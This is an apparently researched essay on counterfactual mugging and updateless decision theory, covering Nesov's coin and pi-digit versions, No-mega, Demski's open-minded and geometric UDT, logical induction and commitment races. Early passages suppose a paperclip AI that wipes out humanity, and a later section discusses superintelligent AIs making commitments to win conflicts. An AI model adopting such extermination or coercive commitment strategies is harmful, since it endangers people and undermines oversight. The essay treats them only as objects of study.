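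Nesov's example was an AI that wants only paperclips and wipes out humanity. It then notices that people might have built an AI with human values instead. To cooperate with that AI, it restores humanity and gives people a share of the future. One commenter objected that human values are a tiny part of the space of possible preferences, so they would get almost nothing. Nesov answered that their share would depend on how likely people had been to build an AI with those values. Another commenter asked why the paperclip AI shouldn't look further back, to when humanity might never have evolved. Nesov thought such remote possibilities would be too unclear to bargain with and would mostly average out.

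### Can an act here produce value there?

One sceptic in the thread didn't believe in the trade. He would keep the $100 because the game is over, and giving it up can't gain him money in another branch.

Nesov replied with a simpler case. The world forks into two branches with equal probability, and agent A develops in one and agent B in the other. Each can produce a small amount of what it values or a larger amount of what the other values, say 10 or 30 units. If both produce what they value themselves, each kind of value has an expected total of 5 before the fork. If both produce what the other values, each expected total is 15.

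The sceptic called this an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with the prisoners in separate worlds instead of separate cells, and said Nesov hadn't explained what would make them cooperate. In Omega's game, the prediction gives the player a reason to cooperate, and Nesov did require A and B to have the same ability to tell whether the other would keep the deal.

Another commenter accepted that committing to pay Omega is sensible but rejected the trade between A and B. He argued that anything A makes for B is useless because B isn't there to use it. Nesov answered that utility measures how good things are by an agent's standards, taking everything into account, and isn't a substance with a location. Perhaps nothing A does matters to B, but if A produces value by B's standards, B can't be indifferent to it.

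He added that people care about places where they don't exist. For example, you wouldn't accept a penny a day for life if it meant everyone else would be tortured forever after your death. The commenter accepted the argument up to that point but suspected that Nesov had applied it to cases where its premise doesn't hold.

That suspicion seems justified. Real people will suffer in the world after your death, whereas nobody will ever live in the heads world if it is only a possibility. The example shows that you can care about events you won't be present for, but leaves open whether you can care about events that never happen. Nesov acknowledged that someone might not value events in counterfactual worlds at all, in which case A can't produce anything B values and they have nothing to trade.

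In *Counterfactual trade*, owencb (2015) suggested that the golden rule could come from trading with a counterfactual world in which your positions are reversed. You help someone here, and in return that person's counterpart helps yours. This might also explain why people feel less obligation to distant strangers, since it is harder to imagine swapping places with them. Such a trade requires each side to care about the other's partner.

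A commenter called Lumifer asked how anyone can trade with "a figment of one's own imagination". owencb replied that in a large enough multiverse, people like the ones you imagine exist somewhere, and that even if they don't, acting as if you were trading with them might be a convenient way of cooperating with real people who reason similarly. Lumifer pointed out that if the people in other branches exist, they aren't counterfactual.

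Both answers replace the imaginary trading partner with a real one. Neither works in Nesov's case, because he stipulates that there is no sizeable branch where the coin landed heads and that paying can't improve any future dealings. Someone who pays in that case must either care about the heads world for its own sake or have a reason to pay that doesn't depend on caring about it.

### Updating as a change in what you care about

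A proposal called pseudo-Bayesian decision theory makes this kind of caring easier to describe. Normally, you give heads a probability of zero after hearing "tails". Under this proposal, you still treat the heads world as possible but stop caring what happens in it. More exactly, you stop caring about worlds that contain no conscious observer with your present experiences. The heads world is one of these, because you exist there but never hear "tails".

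The two descriptions lead to the same choice:

value of paying, if you rule out heads = 0 × $10,000 + 1 × (−$100) = −$100

value of paying, if you stop caring about heads = ½ × 0 × $10,000 + ½ × (−$100) = −$50

Refusing is worth zero in both cases and paying is worth less, so you refuse. Updating on your evidence always leads to the same choice as giving zero weight to the worlds that don't fit it, because both remove those worlds from the calculation. Updating also divides what is left by the probability of the evidence, but this affects every option equally, so it can't change which is best.

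Whether updating changes your beliefs or which worlds you care about affects how you interpret someone who pays Omega when you wouldn't. If it changes beliefs, she appears to ignore a fact she knows, but if it changes concern, she accepts the fact and cares about more worlds than you do. According to a related comment under *EDT with updating double counts*, excluding worlds where you don't exist changes nothing in normal situations, but in unusual ones it determines whether you act like an updateless agent.

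A drawback of the proposal is that if you cared about both worlds before the toss and care about only one afterwards, your values have foreseeably changed. So before the toss you have the same kind of reason as Ulysses to bind yourself, in your case against later indifference to the other world.

### Caring less about the other world

If updating changes what you care about, it doesn't have to reduce your concern for the other world all the way to zero. You might care about the heads world less than the tails world without being indifferent to it. Let *w* be the weight you give a dollar there, with a dollar in the tails world counting as 1. For a prize of *g* dollars and a cost of *c*, at equal odds,

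value of paying = ½ × *w* × *g* − ½ × *c*

so you should pay when *w* × *g* is greater than *c*. With *w* equal to 1, this is the ordinary break-even rule for a fair coin. The calculation assumes that you count the prize as depending on your answer, as UDT does. Under CDT you would refuse at any weight.

| Weight on the heads world | Prize needed to justify paying $100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than $100 |
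| 0.9 | more than about $111 |
| 0.5 | more than $200 |
| 0.02 | more than $5,000 |
| 0.01 | more than $10,000 |
| 0 | no prize is enough |

At Nesov's stakes, paying makes sense even for someone who cares very little about the other world. With a weight of 0.02, the $10,000 prize counts as $200, which is twice the $100 cost. But if Omega offers only $101, even a weight of 0.9 is too low, because the prize counts as $90.90. Someone who would pay when the prize is $10,000 but not when it is $101 may therefore be consistent, if she cares about the other world but less than about this one.

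Such a weight could also come from caring fully about some things in the other world and not at all about others. Suppose you care about other people in every possible world, but about yourself only in the actual one. If you value a dollar for charity as much as a dollar for yourself and give away 2 per cent of your money, your weight on the heads world is 0.02.

Partial concern for the heads world narrows the conflict between your earlier and later judgements, but only continued equal concern for both worlds removes it. Suppose you count both worlds equally before the toss but, after hearing "tails", give the heads world 0.9 times the weight of the tails world. You would commit beforehand for any prize above $100 but pay afterwards only for prizes above about $111. For a prize between those amounts, you would benefit from a binding contract, with an expected gain of at most about $5.56.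 With a weight of 0.02, the range is $100 to $5,000, and a contract could be worth nearly $2,450.

### An agent who cares only about the actual world

An agent who gives the non-actual world zero weight refuses to pay Omega, whatever the prize. Her values don't have to change when she hears "tails". Suppose she has only ever wanted money in the actual world, whichever world that turns out to be. Before the toss, either world might be actual, so committing to pay is worth $4,950 to her. After tails, she knows which world is actual and refuses. She still wants the same thing, just as someone who wants good weather wherever she is keeps that preference when she travels.

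This agent is coherent in the ordinary sense. At each moment she ranks her options consistently and acts on that ranking and everything she knows. To give her a reason to pay, you would have to offer something she wants, but paying only brings a benefit in a world she doesn't care about. She already knows that her earlier self would have wanted her to pay, and she can explain that preference by what she didn't know then.

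In the thread under *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, a commenter made much the same case. He argued that the best program to give yourself before you learn the result is one that pays, but the best one afterwards keeps the $100, because knowing more about the world lets you write a better program. Nesov replied that you could have written any such later program in advance, as an instruction to follow if that result came up. Whatever you do on hearing "tails" can therefore count as following an instruction you already had. That is a good reason to think about rules instead of isolated acts, but it doesn't settle whether to judge the rule by the odds before the toss or by what you know now. The agent who cares only about the actual world uses what she knows now.

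Nesov replied that you could have programmed any response to the result before you learned it, as an instruction to follow if that result came up. What you do on hearing "tails" can therefore count as carrying out an instruction already in your mind. That is a good reason to think about rules instead of isolated acts, but it doesn't settle whether to judge the rule by the odds before the toss or by what you know now. The agent who cares only about the actual world uses what she knows now.

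Indexical values are values that refer to "me", "now" or "the actual world". A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* considers the possibility that updating is correct for people with such values, then asks whether it is correct to have them, and could imagine the answer going either way.

### Agents who might never have existed

If the other world matters for its own sake, the trade could extend well beyond coin tosses. Armstrong considers a universal agreement in which every possible agent helps promote the others' values, ignoring the fact that it is the one that exists. He rejects it because an agent that already exists never profits from such a deal.

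Armstrong calls the universal agreement insurance that always arrives too late because, unlike in the counterfactual mugging, no earlier self could have profited from joining in time. He adds that someone who stays out has no reason to regret it later, so she is under no pressure to change how she decides.

His argument applies to A and B, who develop only after the world has forked. Nesov's calculation shows that both kinds of value do better on average if each agent serves the other, but neither agent existed before the fork to want that average. The argument also applies to the paperclip AI. If that AI has wanted only paperclips from its first moment, it never had a chance to insure itself against people building a different AI.

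Armstrong allows some exceptions. Agreeing could benefit you if you might be a simulation that someone is running before either agent exists. It could also benefit you if a large network of agents enforced the agreement, since refusing would then harm you in the actual world. If modal realism were true and you cared about worlds where you never existed, you would also want to make such deals. He sees no philosophical difference between those worlds and distant parts of our own that we can't affect.

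The last exception requires you both to believe in the other worlds and to care about them, but caring can be enough without belief. Suppose Omega tells you that you might have been born with different values, and that this other version of you would have spent $10,000 on your causes if you would spend $100 on hers. If you give no weight to your causes in worlds that never came about, you should refuse. If you give them a weight of 0.02, the calculation that favours paying after tails also favours accepting this deal, even though no earlier self could have agreed to it. To pay Omega but refuse this deal, you would need a reason for paying that depends on whether an earlier self could have agreed.

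## Which probabilities should set the terms of the trade?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends paying Omega because heads and tails were equally likely before the toss. Nesov's story supplies those odds, but a real agent would also have beliefs about which predictors exist and what they reward, and some of those beliefs would reverse the recommendation. The recommendation also depends on how far back she imagines choosing, because she held different probabilities at different times.

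### A predictor that rewards refusal

Both updateless agents and causal decision theorists who want to commit in advance have to allow for No-mega, a predictor described in the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging* that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. At Nesov's stakes, committing to pay is worthwhile only if the probability *n* of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below about 0.33. One commenter got 9/29, or about 0.31, by counting in thousands of dollars and entering Omega's $100 as 1 instead of 0.1. The commenter was still right that whether UDT pays depends on *n*, which explanations of the case usually leave out.

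If *n* is one half, the better policy changes twice as you learn more:

| What you know when you compare the policies | Value of paying minus value of refusing |
|---|---|
| Either predictor might come | −$2,525 |
| Omega has come but hasn't tossed the coin | +$4,950 |
| Omega has come and the coin landed tails | −$100 |

One reply in the thread was that No-mega stops mattering once you have met Omega, which moves you from the top row to the middle one. A critic objected that an updateless agent isn't supposed to update. If she can disregard No-mega because she has met Omega, she can also disregard heads because she has heard "tails", which puts her in the bottom row. To stop in the middle row, she needs a reason to update on meeting Omega but not on hearing "tails".

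No-mega pays her according to what she would do if Omega asked, so her answer to Omega also matters in No-mega's worlds, even though Omega never appears there. Omega's absence is therefore no reason for her to ignore No-mega. One participant admitted overlooking this.

An updateless agent therefore can't use the reply, but she can still pay if No-mega was improbable from the start. A comment under *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* argues that an agent with a broad, realistic prior pays because muggers like Omega are more likely to exist than anti-muggers like No-mega.

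Omega has to be just over twice as likely as No-mega for paying to be better. The Solomonoff prior, a well-known broad prior, favours worlds that a short computer program can describe, and each extra binary digit in the program roughly halves the probability. If No-mega needs one digit more than Omega, *n* is one third and refusing is better by about $33. If it needs two digits more, *n* is one fifth and paying is better by $1,960. Nobody knows the real lengths. No-mega's rule refers to Omega's game, which suggests that No-mega needs a longer program, but the thread contains no calculation.

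You can also invent a predictor that rewards the people No-mega would not. If this predictor is exactly as likely as No-mega, the two cancel out and only Omega's own offer matters. The commenter who suggested this felt that No-mega was somehow cheating, but admitted having no formal way to tell legitimate problems from illegitimate ones.

### Which of your past opinions counts?

Even if Omega is the only predictor, you may have assigned different probabilities at different times to the event it bets on. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from 2009, replaces the coin with an urn holding either a red or a blue marble. If the marble is red, Omega may give you 1,000 units of utility, and if it is blue, Omega asks you for 1,000. You have investigated the marble for a long time, and your probability for red has risen and fallen over your life.

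With equal stakes, committing is worthwhile only if red is more likely than blue. Suppose your probability for red was 0.7 at the age of 20, 0.4 at 30 and 0.6 at 40. Committing would have been worth 400 units at 20, −200 at 30 and 200 at 40. When Omega shows you a blue marble and asks for payment, the rule "do what you would have committed to do" doesn't determine whether you should pay, because you would have committed at 20 and 40 but not at 30.

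This difficulty is easy to miss in Nesov's coin example because most people give heads a probability of one half right up to the toss, and at his stakes the commitment is worthwhile unless that probability falls below 1/101.

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Abram Demski notes that Omega's request begins with the news that the coin landed tails, so anyone who applies UDT must first construct a prior in which it might have landed heads. Demski considers this step extremely important and worth studying. An agent created already facing the problem could start with the right prior, but a realistic agent has to learn that predictors like Omega exist and that they keep their word.

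### Paying every week for the same toss

Demski tests the fixed prior with a version in which Omega keeps coming back. You pay $100 after tails. The next week, Omega asks again and explains that it is using the same toss. Your prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so if paying was a good deal last week, it is a good deal now. In the third week, Omega tells you that it will ask every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 in every week for which it predicted you would pay on tails.

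The totals grow at a constant rate:

| Weeks of paying | Tails world | Heads world | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| 100 | −$10,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$495,000 |
| 2,600 (50 years) | −$260,000 | +$26,000,000 | +$12,870,000 |

Demski assumes that you can afford the payments and that each dollar is worth as much to you as the last. Later money counts for somewhat less, so the total value of endless payments stays finite. This discount shrinks gains and losses in the same proportion, so it can't make refusal better. UDT recommends paying forever, although the money lost in the actual world grows without limit. Demski expects that by the hundredth week, many people would feel foolish for spending so much on a heads world that never existed.

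Some commenters thought the repetition added nothing. One compared the weekly requests to a single visit in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. That seems right, since Omega asks for the same sum every week and nobody learns anything new about the coin. Anyone who stops in week 100 should be able to explain why she paid in week 1. Demski later accepted that the example mainly persuades people who already share the intuition, and thought another of his examples was more convincing.

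### Lizard World

In that example, your prior gives you a 50 per cent chance each of living on Earth and in Lizard World. The lizards greatly reward anyone whose policy is to update on evidence in the ordinary way. You then find yourself on Earth, where Omega asks for $100. If the lizards' reward is worth more than the $4,950 you would gain on average from a policy of paying on Earth, then under UDT you should refuse.

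The lizards play the same role as No-mega, but the example makes it clearer that evidence can't help. Even if you spent decades on Earth without seeing a lizard, your answer to Omega would still depend on the 50 per cent prior you started with. A smaller prior would reduce the lizards' influence but not eliminate it. If Lizard World had a prior probability of one in a million, a reward worth about $5 billion would still be enough to make you refuse.

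One commenter asked why this was a special problem for UDT, since an agent that updates might also avoid apples all her life because she believes in a god who rewards people after death for never eating them. Demski replied that her evidence can at least reduce her confidence in such a god, whereas an updateless agent uses only the prior probability of Lizard World.

Another commenter pointed out that for every world that rewards an act, there might be another that punishes it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but doubted that these rewards and punishments would all cancel out. He expected that, with a broad prior, remote possibilities would in many situations influence the agent more than her knowledge of her own world would.

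### Which news may change the policy?

Open-minded updatelessness is a family of proposals for letting an agent revise her prior without updating on everything she learns. The proposals differ over what should prompt a revision.

In the original proposal, *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), you revise your prior after awareness growth, which means thinking of a possibility that had never occurred to you. You ask what prior you should have had at the start if you had been aware of that possibility, then follow whichever policy still open to you is best by that prior. Ordinary evidence about possibilities you already had in mind doesn't change the prior.

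On this view, you still pay Omega after learning that the coin landed tails, because that news is ordinary evidence. But if you committed to paying before you had heard of No-mega, learning of No-mega is awareness growth, so you reconsider. You then stop being a payer if you decide that *n* should have been above 0.33 all along.

Macé and colleagues illustrate their proposal with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice plays against a driver who perfectly predicts her and responds in his own interest. If she would dare no matter what he does, he swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve when he dares, he dares and she gets −1. If they crash, she gets −10. Alice can imagine only sensible opponents, so she plans to dare no matter what.

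Then she sees her opponent dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that he might be crazy and dare whatever she does. If she should have assigned crazy opponents a prior probability of *c*, always daring had an expected value of −10*c*, while being willing to swerve had an expected value of −1. She should therefore swerve if *c* is above one tenth.

A sensible opponent can exploit this by daring on purpose if he knows that daring will make Alice think of crazy drivers and swerve. She then gets −1 instead of the 0 that a stubborn Alice would have got. Macé and colleagues also define a version of their rule that refuses to reconsider when reconsidering would make the agent exploitable. They prefer the exploitable version because the stubborn one can require Alice to follow a policy that seems bad under the prior she now endorses.

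Their rule needs a theory of what the prior should have been, and they leave this open. If Alice treats the two kinds of driver as equally likely, *c* is one half and she swerves. If she considers how a crazy driver would come about, she might settle on one in a hundred and dare. Someone who has just heard of No-mega has the same problem, since the rule requires her to choose a new *n* but doesn't specify which.

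Demski wants ordinary evidence to count as well, after a delay. Under a condition he calls Eventual Learning, the agent always acts on a prior that includes some of her past observations and eventually includes every one. Suppose she takes each fact into account a year after learning it. She pays Nesov's Omega because she has only just learned the result of the toss. If Omega returns every week with the same toss, she pays for 52 weeks, loses $5,200 and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, she keeps paying.

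The length of the delay in that example is arbitrary, and the condition doesn't specify one. Demski offers Eventual Learning mainly to show how a UDT agent can refuse to learn, and doesn't insist on it as a rule of rationality. He suspects the real dividing line involves uncertainty about which prior we ought to endorse, but he hasn't found a precise condition.

An imaginary opponent in Demski's essay objects that UDT departs from the best response to the actual world only when it has a good reason, and that open-mindedness means ignoring that reason. An agent with a one-year delay would also want to bind herself during that year to keep paying Omega afterwards, which is the kind of inconsistency UDT was supposed to remove. Demski answers that a reason from the prior is good only if the prior is good. He adds that nobody has proved that a UDT agent would choose to keep its decision procedure,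 and that an agent with a broad and ignorant prior might well want to replace it.

Another objection is that no kind of information is safe to update on in every possible environment. A predictor could punish you for revising your prior when you think of something new, just as Omega withholds its prize from people who would refuse to pay on hearing "tails". Demski accepts this and is willing to assume that such cases don't occur, as long as the resulting theory behaves fairly sensibly when they do.

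### Letting the possibilities bargain

Demski also considers treating the possible worlds as parties to a negotiation, so that none of them can demand unlimited sacrifices from another. In a toy version, you start with $500 and Omega will ask for $100 five times on the same toss. You choose how often to pay by multiplying your final wealth in the two worlds and looking for the largest product:

| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
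|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Paying twice is best. But an ordinary updateless agent whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth would also pay twice, because adding two logarithms ranks the options the same way as multiplying the two amounts. The table therefore doesn't show that bargaining is needed to limit the payments. Demski uses bargaining because he assumes that each extra dollar adds the same utility.

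The toy version also assumes that the agents in both worlds get nothing if they fail to agree. If each keeps its $500 instead, the agent in the tails world can only lose by paying and has no reason to agree. Demski recognizes this difficulty and suggests that paying Omega might be part of some larger bargain.

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) turns the idea into a rule. You divide your prior into hypotheses and calculate your expected utility under each if you just updated on your evidence. You then choose the policy that maximizes the product of the gains over that baseline across the hypotheses. This is equivalent to following UDT with a different prior, which he calls "fair" in contrast to the agent's "honest" one.

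His motivating example is a machine that doesn't know whether people value rainbows or puppies and gives each an even chance. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. A machine that finds out and acts accordingly averages 95, while one that always makes rainbows averages 50, so UDT recommends finding out.

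Now suppose the correct value also applies to what the machine would have done in the other world. Always making rainbows then averages 100, because it is worth 200 if rainbows are right and nothing if puppies are. Finding out which is right still averages 95, so UDT now recommends making rainbows even when the evidence for puppies is overwhelming. The bargaining rule would give the puppy hypothesis at least as much expected value as a machine that updates would.

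One commenter thought that always making rainbows was the right answer if people really care about both worlds equally. Demski replied that the even odds represent uncertainty about which value is the true one, not a liking for both.

Demski doesn't apply his rule to Omega, but the result would depend on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying brings only a loss under tails, so the agent refuses. If "Omega tosses a fair coin" is a single hypothesis, paying brings an average gain of $4,950 under it, so the agent pays. The dispute about updating on the coin therefore becomes a dispute about where to divide the prior. Demski also acknowledges that the rule allows no improvements when two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, because any change that is better under one is worse under the other.

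### Learning against commitment

Martín Soto doubts that any such refinement can remove the underlying conflict. His *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) responds to the claim that superintelligent AIs will avoid destructive conflicts with one another by being updateless. He argues that every agent has to decide how far her later acts should depend on what she learns. The more they depend on it, the better she can respond to surprises and correct her mistakes, but the more easily others can manipulate her through what she sees.

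Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because she can learn anything and still respond as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the problem is that the earlier self had to choose those responses using some prior. Different priors give different answers about when to let an act depend on a fact, and no rule can settle this independently of her beliefs.

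Omega's offer makes the choice of probabilities look easier than it is, because the only relevant fact is how the coin landed and ignoring it loses you just $100. In the game of Chicken, ignoring what the other driver does can cause a crash.

Suppose two updateless drivers have the same payoffs as Alice, and each thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other has committed to daring. Committing to dare then has an expected value of −0.5, compared with −1 for giving way, so both commit and they crash. Each followed the best policy according to her own prior, but both priors were wrong about the other driver.

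Macé and colleagues describe how this can become a race. In Chicken, the first driver to throw her steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other sees it in time. Both drivers therefore have a reason to commit before they have thought carefully. A driver who commits this early may be relying on a poor prior, but if she waits to learn more, her opponent may commit first.

Soto accepts that you should be updateless if you only want to maximise expected value under a given prior. But he objects that agents with different priors can miscoordinate, and he suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average in complicated environments. He gives reasons for this suspicion but no measurements. Greater intelligence might help agents coordinate, but he doubts it would be enough, because smarter agents also get better at tricking one another.

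### When Omega asks for lives

Some commenters under *Counterfactual Mugging* tested whether they would still agree if Omega demanded something much worse. In one version, Omega would have explained how to build a friendly artificial general intelligence if the coin had landed differently, but now asks you to murder 15 people. In another, Omega would have filled ten regions the size of the observable universe with whatever humanity would ideally want, but now asks you to destroy ours. By the usual expected-value calculation, agreeing gains an average of four and a half such regions.

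One reply was that raising the stakes like this doesn't work, because you are more likely to have gone insane than to have received such an offer from Omega. An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega on the grounds that she has met Omega, but she can use this reply, because her prior already included the possibility of delusion.

To see how much it changes, suppose that false requests, whether from delusions or from frauds, are *k* times as common as genuine games with Omega. Complying with a false request costs *c* and wins nothing in any world. For a prize of *g*, a policy of complying is worthwhile when

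*g* > *c* × (1 + 2*k*)

For Nesov's $100, *k* can be as high as 49.5. For the offer to destroy one universe for the sake of ten, it can be no higher than 4.5, because the prize is only ten times the loss instead of a hundred times. Multiplying both the prize and the loss by a billion would not change the limit. The size of the demand matters to this reply only if false requests to kill people are more common, relative to genuine ones, than false requests for $100. They probably are, since a command to kill is a more familiar kind of delusion than a complicated bet about a coin.

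One commenter thought the reply proved too much, because if you are going to doubt your sanity, you should already do so when Omega asks for $100. Another thought it avoided the question and asked, "Conditional on not being insane, what's your answer?" Nesov's stipulations make Omega's honesty certain, so you have to answer that question.

One commenter imagined a world where Omega is familiar and has a long record of keeping its promises, and where other people face similar choices. The demand then felt much less uncomfortable, which the commenter took to mean that some of the original reluctance had come from social constraints rather than pure ethics.

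A person who trusts Omega completely can still pay $100 and refuse to kill. She may hold that murder is wrong whatever it would have achieved on heads. Or she may give the heads world only 5 per cent of the weight she gives the actual world. The $10,000 prize then counts as $500, which justifies paying $100, but ten universes count as half a universe, which doesn't justify destroying this one.

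## What changes if the coin is a mathematical fact?

With a physical coin, an updateless agent can keep using the odds she gave it before the toss. If a mathematical fact replaces the coin, she is uncertain only because she hasn't done a calculation, which she could do at any time. She therefore has to decide how much to calculate before she settles on a policy, and nobody has found a good general rule for that.

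### A digit of pi

In September 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* introduced a version that replaces the coin toss with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. An even digit counts as tails and an odd one as heads, and the other terms stay the same. Omega tells you it has just worked out that the digit is 8, so it asks you for $100. A fact used this way is called a logical coin.

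If you can't work out the 10,000th digit of pi in your head, odd and even seem equally likely, and a policy of paying is worth $4,950 as before. But the digit is even, and there is no possible world in which it is odd, whereas the coin in the original story could have landed heads. Even if every possible world were real, as Lewis thought, nobody in any of them would win a prize that depends on this digit being odd.

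The odds are also less stable. Thinking harder about a fair coin before the toss won't change your estimate from one half, but running a short computer program would have made you certain of the digit before Omega arrived.

Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could land either way but a mathematical truth couldn't be different. In the comments, he suggested that something "could" happen if an agent has to consider it while deciding. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit has to plan for both answers, even though one of them is impossible.

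### Predicting what you would do in an impossible world

When the digit is odd, Omega needs to know what you would do if it were even before awarding the prize. Nesov illustrates this with the 10,001st digit, which is 5. Suppose you are a program that calculates the digit and hands over $100 only if it is odd. The unedited program pays, because 5 is odd. But Omega replaces the calculation with the answer "even" and runs the rest. The edited program keeps its money, so you don't get the prize.

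One commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega's question were about the number 0, and how Omega could work out what anyone would do if 0 were odd. The commenter thought this had no objective answer because it depends on how Omega makes the edit. Nesov replied that some facts are easier to isolate than others. A program can keep all its information about a distant digit of pi in a single procedure, but almost everything else it does depends on treating 1 as odd.

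The difficulty disappears if Omega only has to know how you would respond to hearing that the digit is even, since it can run your program on that news whether or not it is true. But this works only if you believe Omega without checking. A commenter on the LessWrong post *should logical probabilities be updateless too* pointed out that if you check the digit before paying, you will find that it is odd. It is then unclear what you would have done after confirming that it was even, unless you imagine that your calculator broke.

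Another suggestion there was to compare proofs. If the digit is odd, "if it is even, you pay" and "if it is even, you refuse" are both true, because anything follows from a falsehood. Omega could use whichever statement has the shorter proof. A critic asked why an agent should lose the prize just because the digit itself happened to have a very short proof. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* adds that a valid proof can run backwards from an agent's act to its cause. That is acceptable in logic, but it isn't what people mean when they ask what would happen if the agent acted differently.

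In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares call reasoning about impossible suppositions a technical difficulty, not a philosophical one. They point out that mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that they give no method for calculating probabilities under such suppositions. The example also fits your position better than Omega's, because the mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, just as you don't know the digit. Omega knows that the digit is odd and still has to work out what you would do if it were even.

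### Giving odds on mathematics

Standard probability theory doesn't allow the even odds that make paying attractive. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *Logical Induction* (2016) that a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. Every claim implies a mathematical truth, so you would have to be at least as sure of the correct digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent who followed the rules perfectly would never be uncertain about the digit.

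Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them with further computation. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. Roughly, it requires that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from those prices at limited risk. For distant, hard-to-predict digits of a number such as pi, it eventually gives each of the ten possible values a probability of about 10 per cent, so an even digit has a probability of about 50 per cent.

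These odds change as the agent thinks, so ignoring what Omega tells her isn't enough. If she can calculate the digit herself, she will give no weight to the possibility that it is odd, even though she hasn't updated on any observation.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the conflict this creates. A weak program that can't calculate the digit should pay, while a strong program that can calculate it as easily as 1 = 1 should refuse. But if the weak program has to write the strong one, it will make it pay, because by the weak program's own odds that is worth $4,950. The strong program then has to keep paying for the sake of a world that it can calculate is impossible.

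The workshop's solution is for the weak program to choose which program to run next, not which answer to give. It can choose one that calculates the digit for ordinary bets but pays Omega whatever the digit is. Forbidding the strong program to calculate at all wouldn't solve the problem, because it would give up winnings on ordinary bets. Suppose someone offers an even-money bet of $100 on whether the digit is odd or even, and lets the program choose its side. The program wins $100 if it calculates the digit first, but only breaks even on average if it guesses.

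### A program that pays without knowing what refusing is worth

A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* tried to make the problem precise with a short program in which everyone reasons by searching for proofs. The agent can find only short proofs. The predictor can find medium-length ones, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely. Settling the digit takes a long proof. In terms of Nesov's digit, the program works like this:

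```
Payoff:
    if the digit is even and the agent pays:  -$100
    if the digit is odd, and there is a medium proof that
        "if the digit is even, the agent pays":  +$10,000
    otherwise:  $0

Agent:
    look through all short proofs of statements of the form
        "if I do X, I get Y on an even digit and Z on an odd one"
    do the X with the highest Y + Z
```

If the agent pays, a medium-length proof can show that it does by simulating the agent. This conditional has a short proof, so the agent can prove that paying brings −$100 on an even digit and $10,000 on an odd one. The total is $9,900, twice the usual $4,950, because the program adds the payoffs instead of averaging them.

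To refuse, the agent would have to find a proof that refusing brings more than $9,900. The only way to get more is to keep the $100 on an even digit and still win the prize on an odd one, for a total of $10,000. That requires a medium proof that "if the digit is even, the agent pays". But if the agent refuses, there is a medium proof that it refuses. Together, these would prove that the digit is odd. Since settling the digit takes a long proof, the agent can't refuse, so it pays.

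The commenter called this a "huge problem", even though the answer is right, because the argument relies on the digit being hard to calculate, and the agent doesn't know that it is. For all the agent can prove, there might be a medium-length proof that the digit is odd. "If the digit is even, the agent pays" would then be provable for every agent, because its premise is provably false, and Omega would reward refusers too. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove at least that medium-length proofs never lead to a contradiction, which it can't do with short proofs.

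So the agent finds a value for paying but can't find one for refusing. It would apparently pay even if the prize were only $50. Paying would then bring a total of −$50, but the agent still couldn't prove that refusing brings $0, so it would choose to pay because that was the only option it had a value for.

Someone replied that an agent using logical induction could instead estimate how hard the digit is to compute, from experience or from the assumptions behind cryptography. If it couldn't tell, it should allow some chance that the predictor could compute the digit. The commenter conceded that this might work, and suggested that the agent spend a small fixed amount of time choosing a successor program and then run that program. But an agent that chooses too quickly may choose a terrible successor.

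### How long to think before choosing a policy

Demski had studied a similar method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). An agent runs logical induction for a short time, then uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy for how to use whatever it works out later. With a logical coin, the agent pays as long as the coin's outcome was too hard to calculate at the early stage.

An agent that fixes its policy too late already knows the digit and refuses to pay. If it fixes its policy too early, it may not understand what a predictor is or how its own choice affects the prize. The easier the fact is to work out, the earlier the agent has to fix its policy if it is to pay, and at earlier stages it also takes wilder possibilities seriously. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it offers no principle for choosing when to fix the policy.

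Demski's example in the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness* is a large number that may or may not be prime. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the number is composite and would have given you $10,000 if it had been prime. He asks how many shortcuts for recognising primes you should use before deciding whether the gamble is worthwhile.

The answer can change your decision more than once. Suppose the number is close to 10¹⁰⁰, ends in 7 and isn't divisible by 3. About one number in 230 of that size is prime. Here is what a policy of paying is worth at each stage of checking:

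| What you have taken into account | Probability that it is prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only its size | 0.43% | −$56 |
| Its last digit as well | 1.09% | +$10 |
| That 3 doesn't divide it either | 1.63% | +$64 |
| A full test, which finds it composite | 0% | −$100 |

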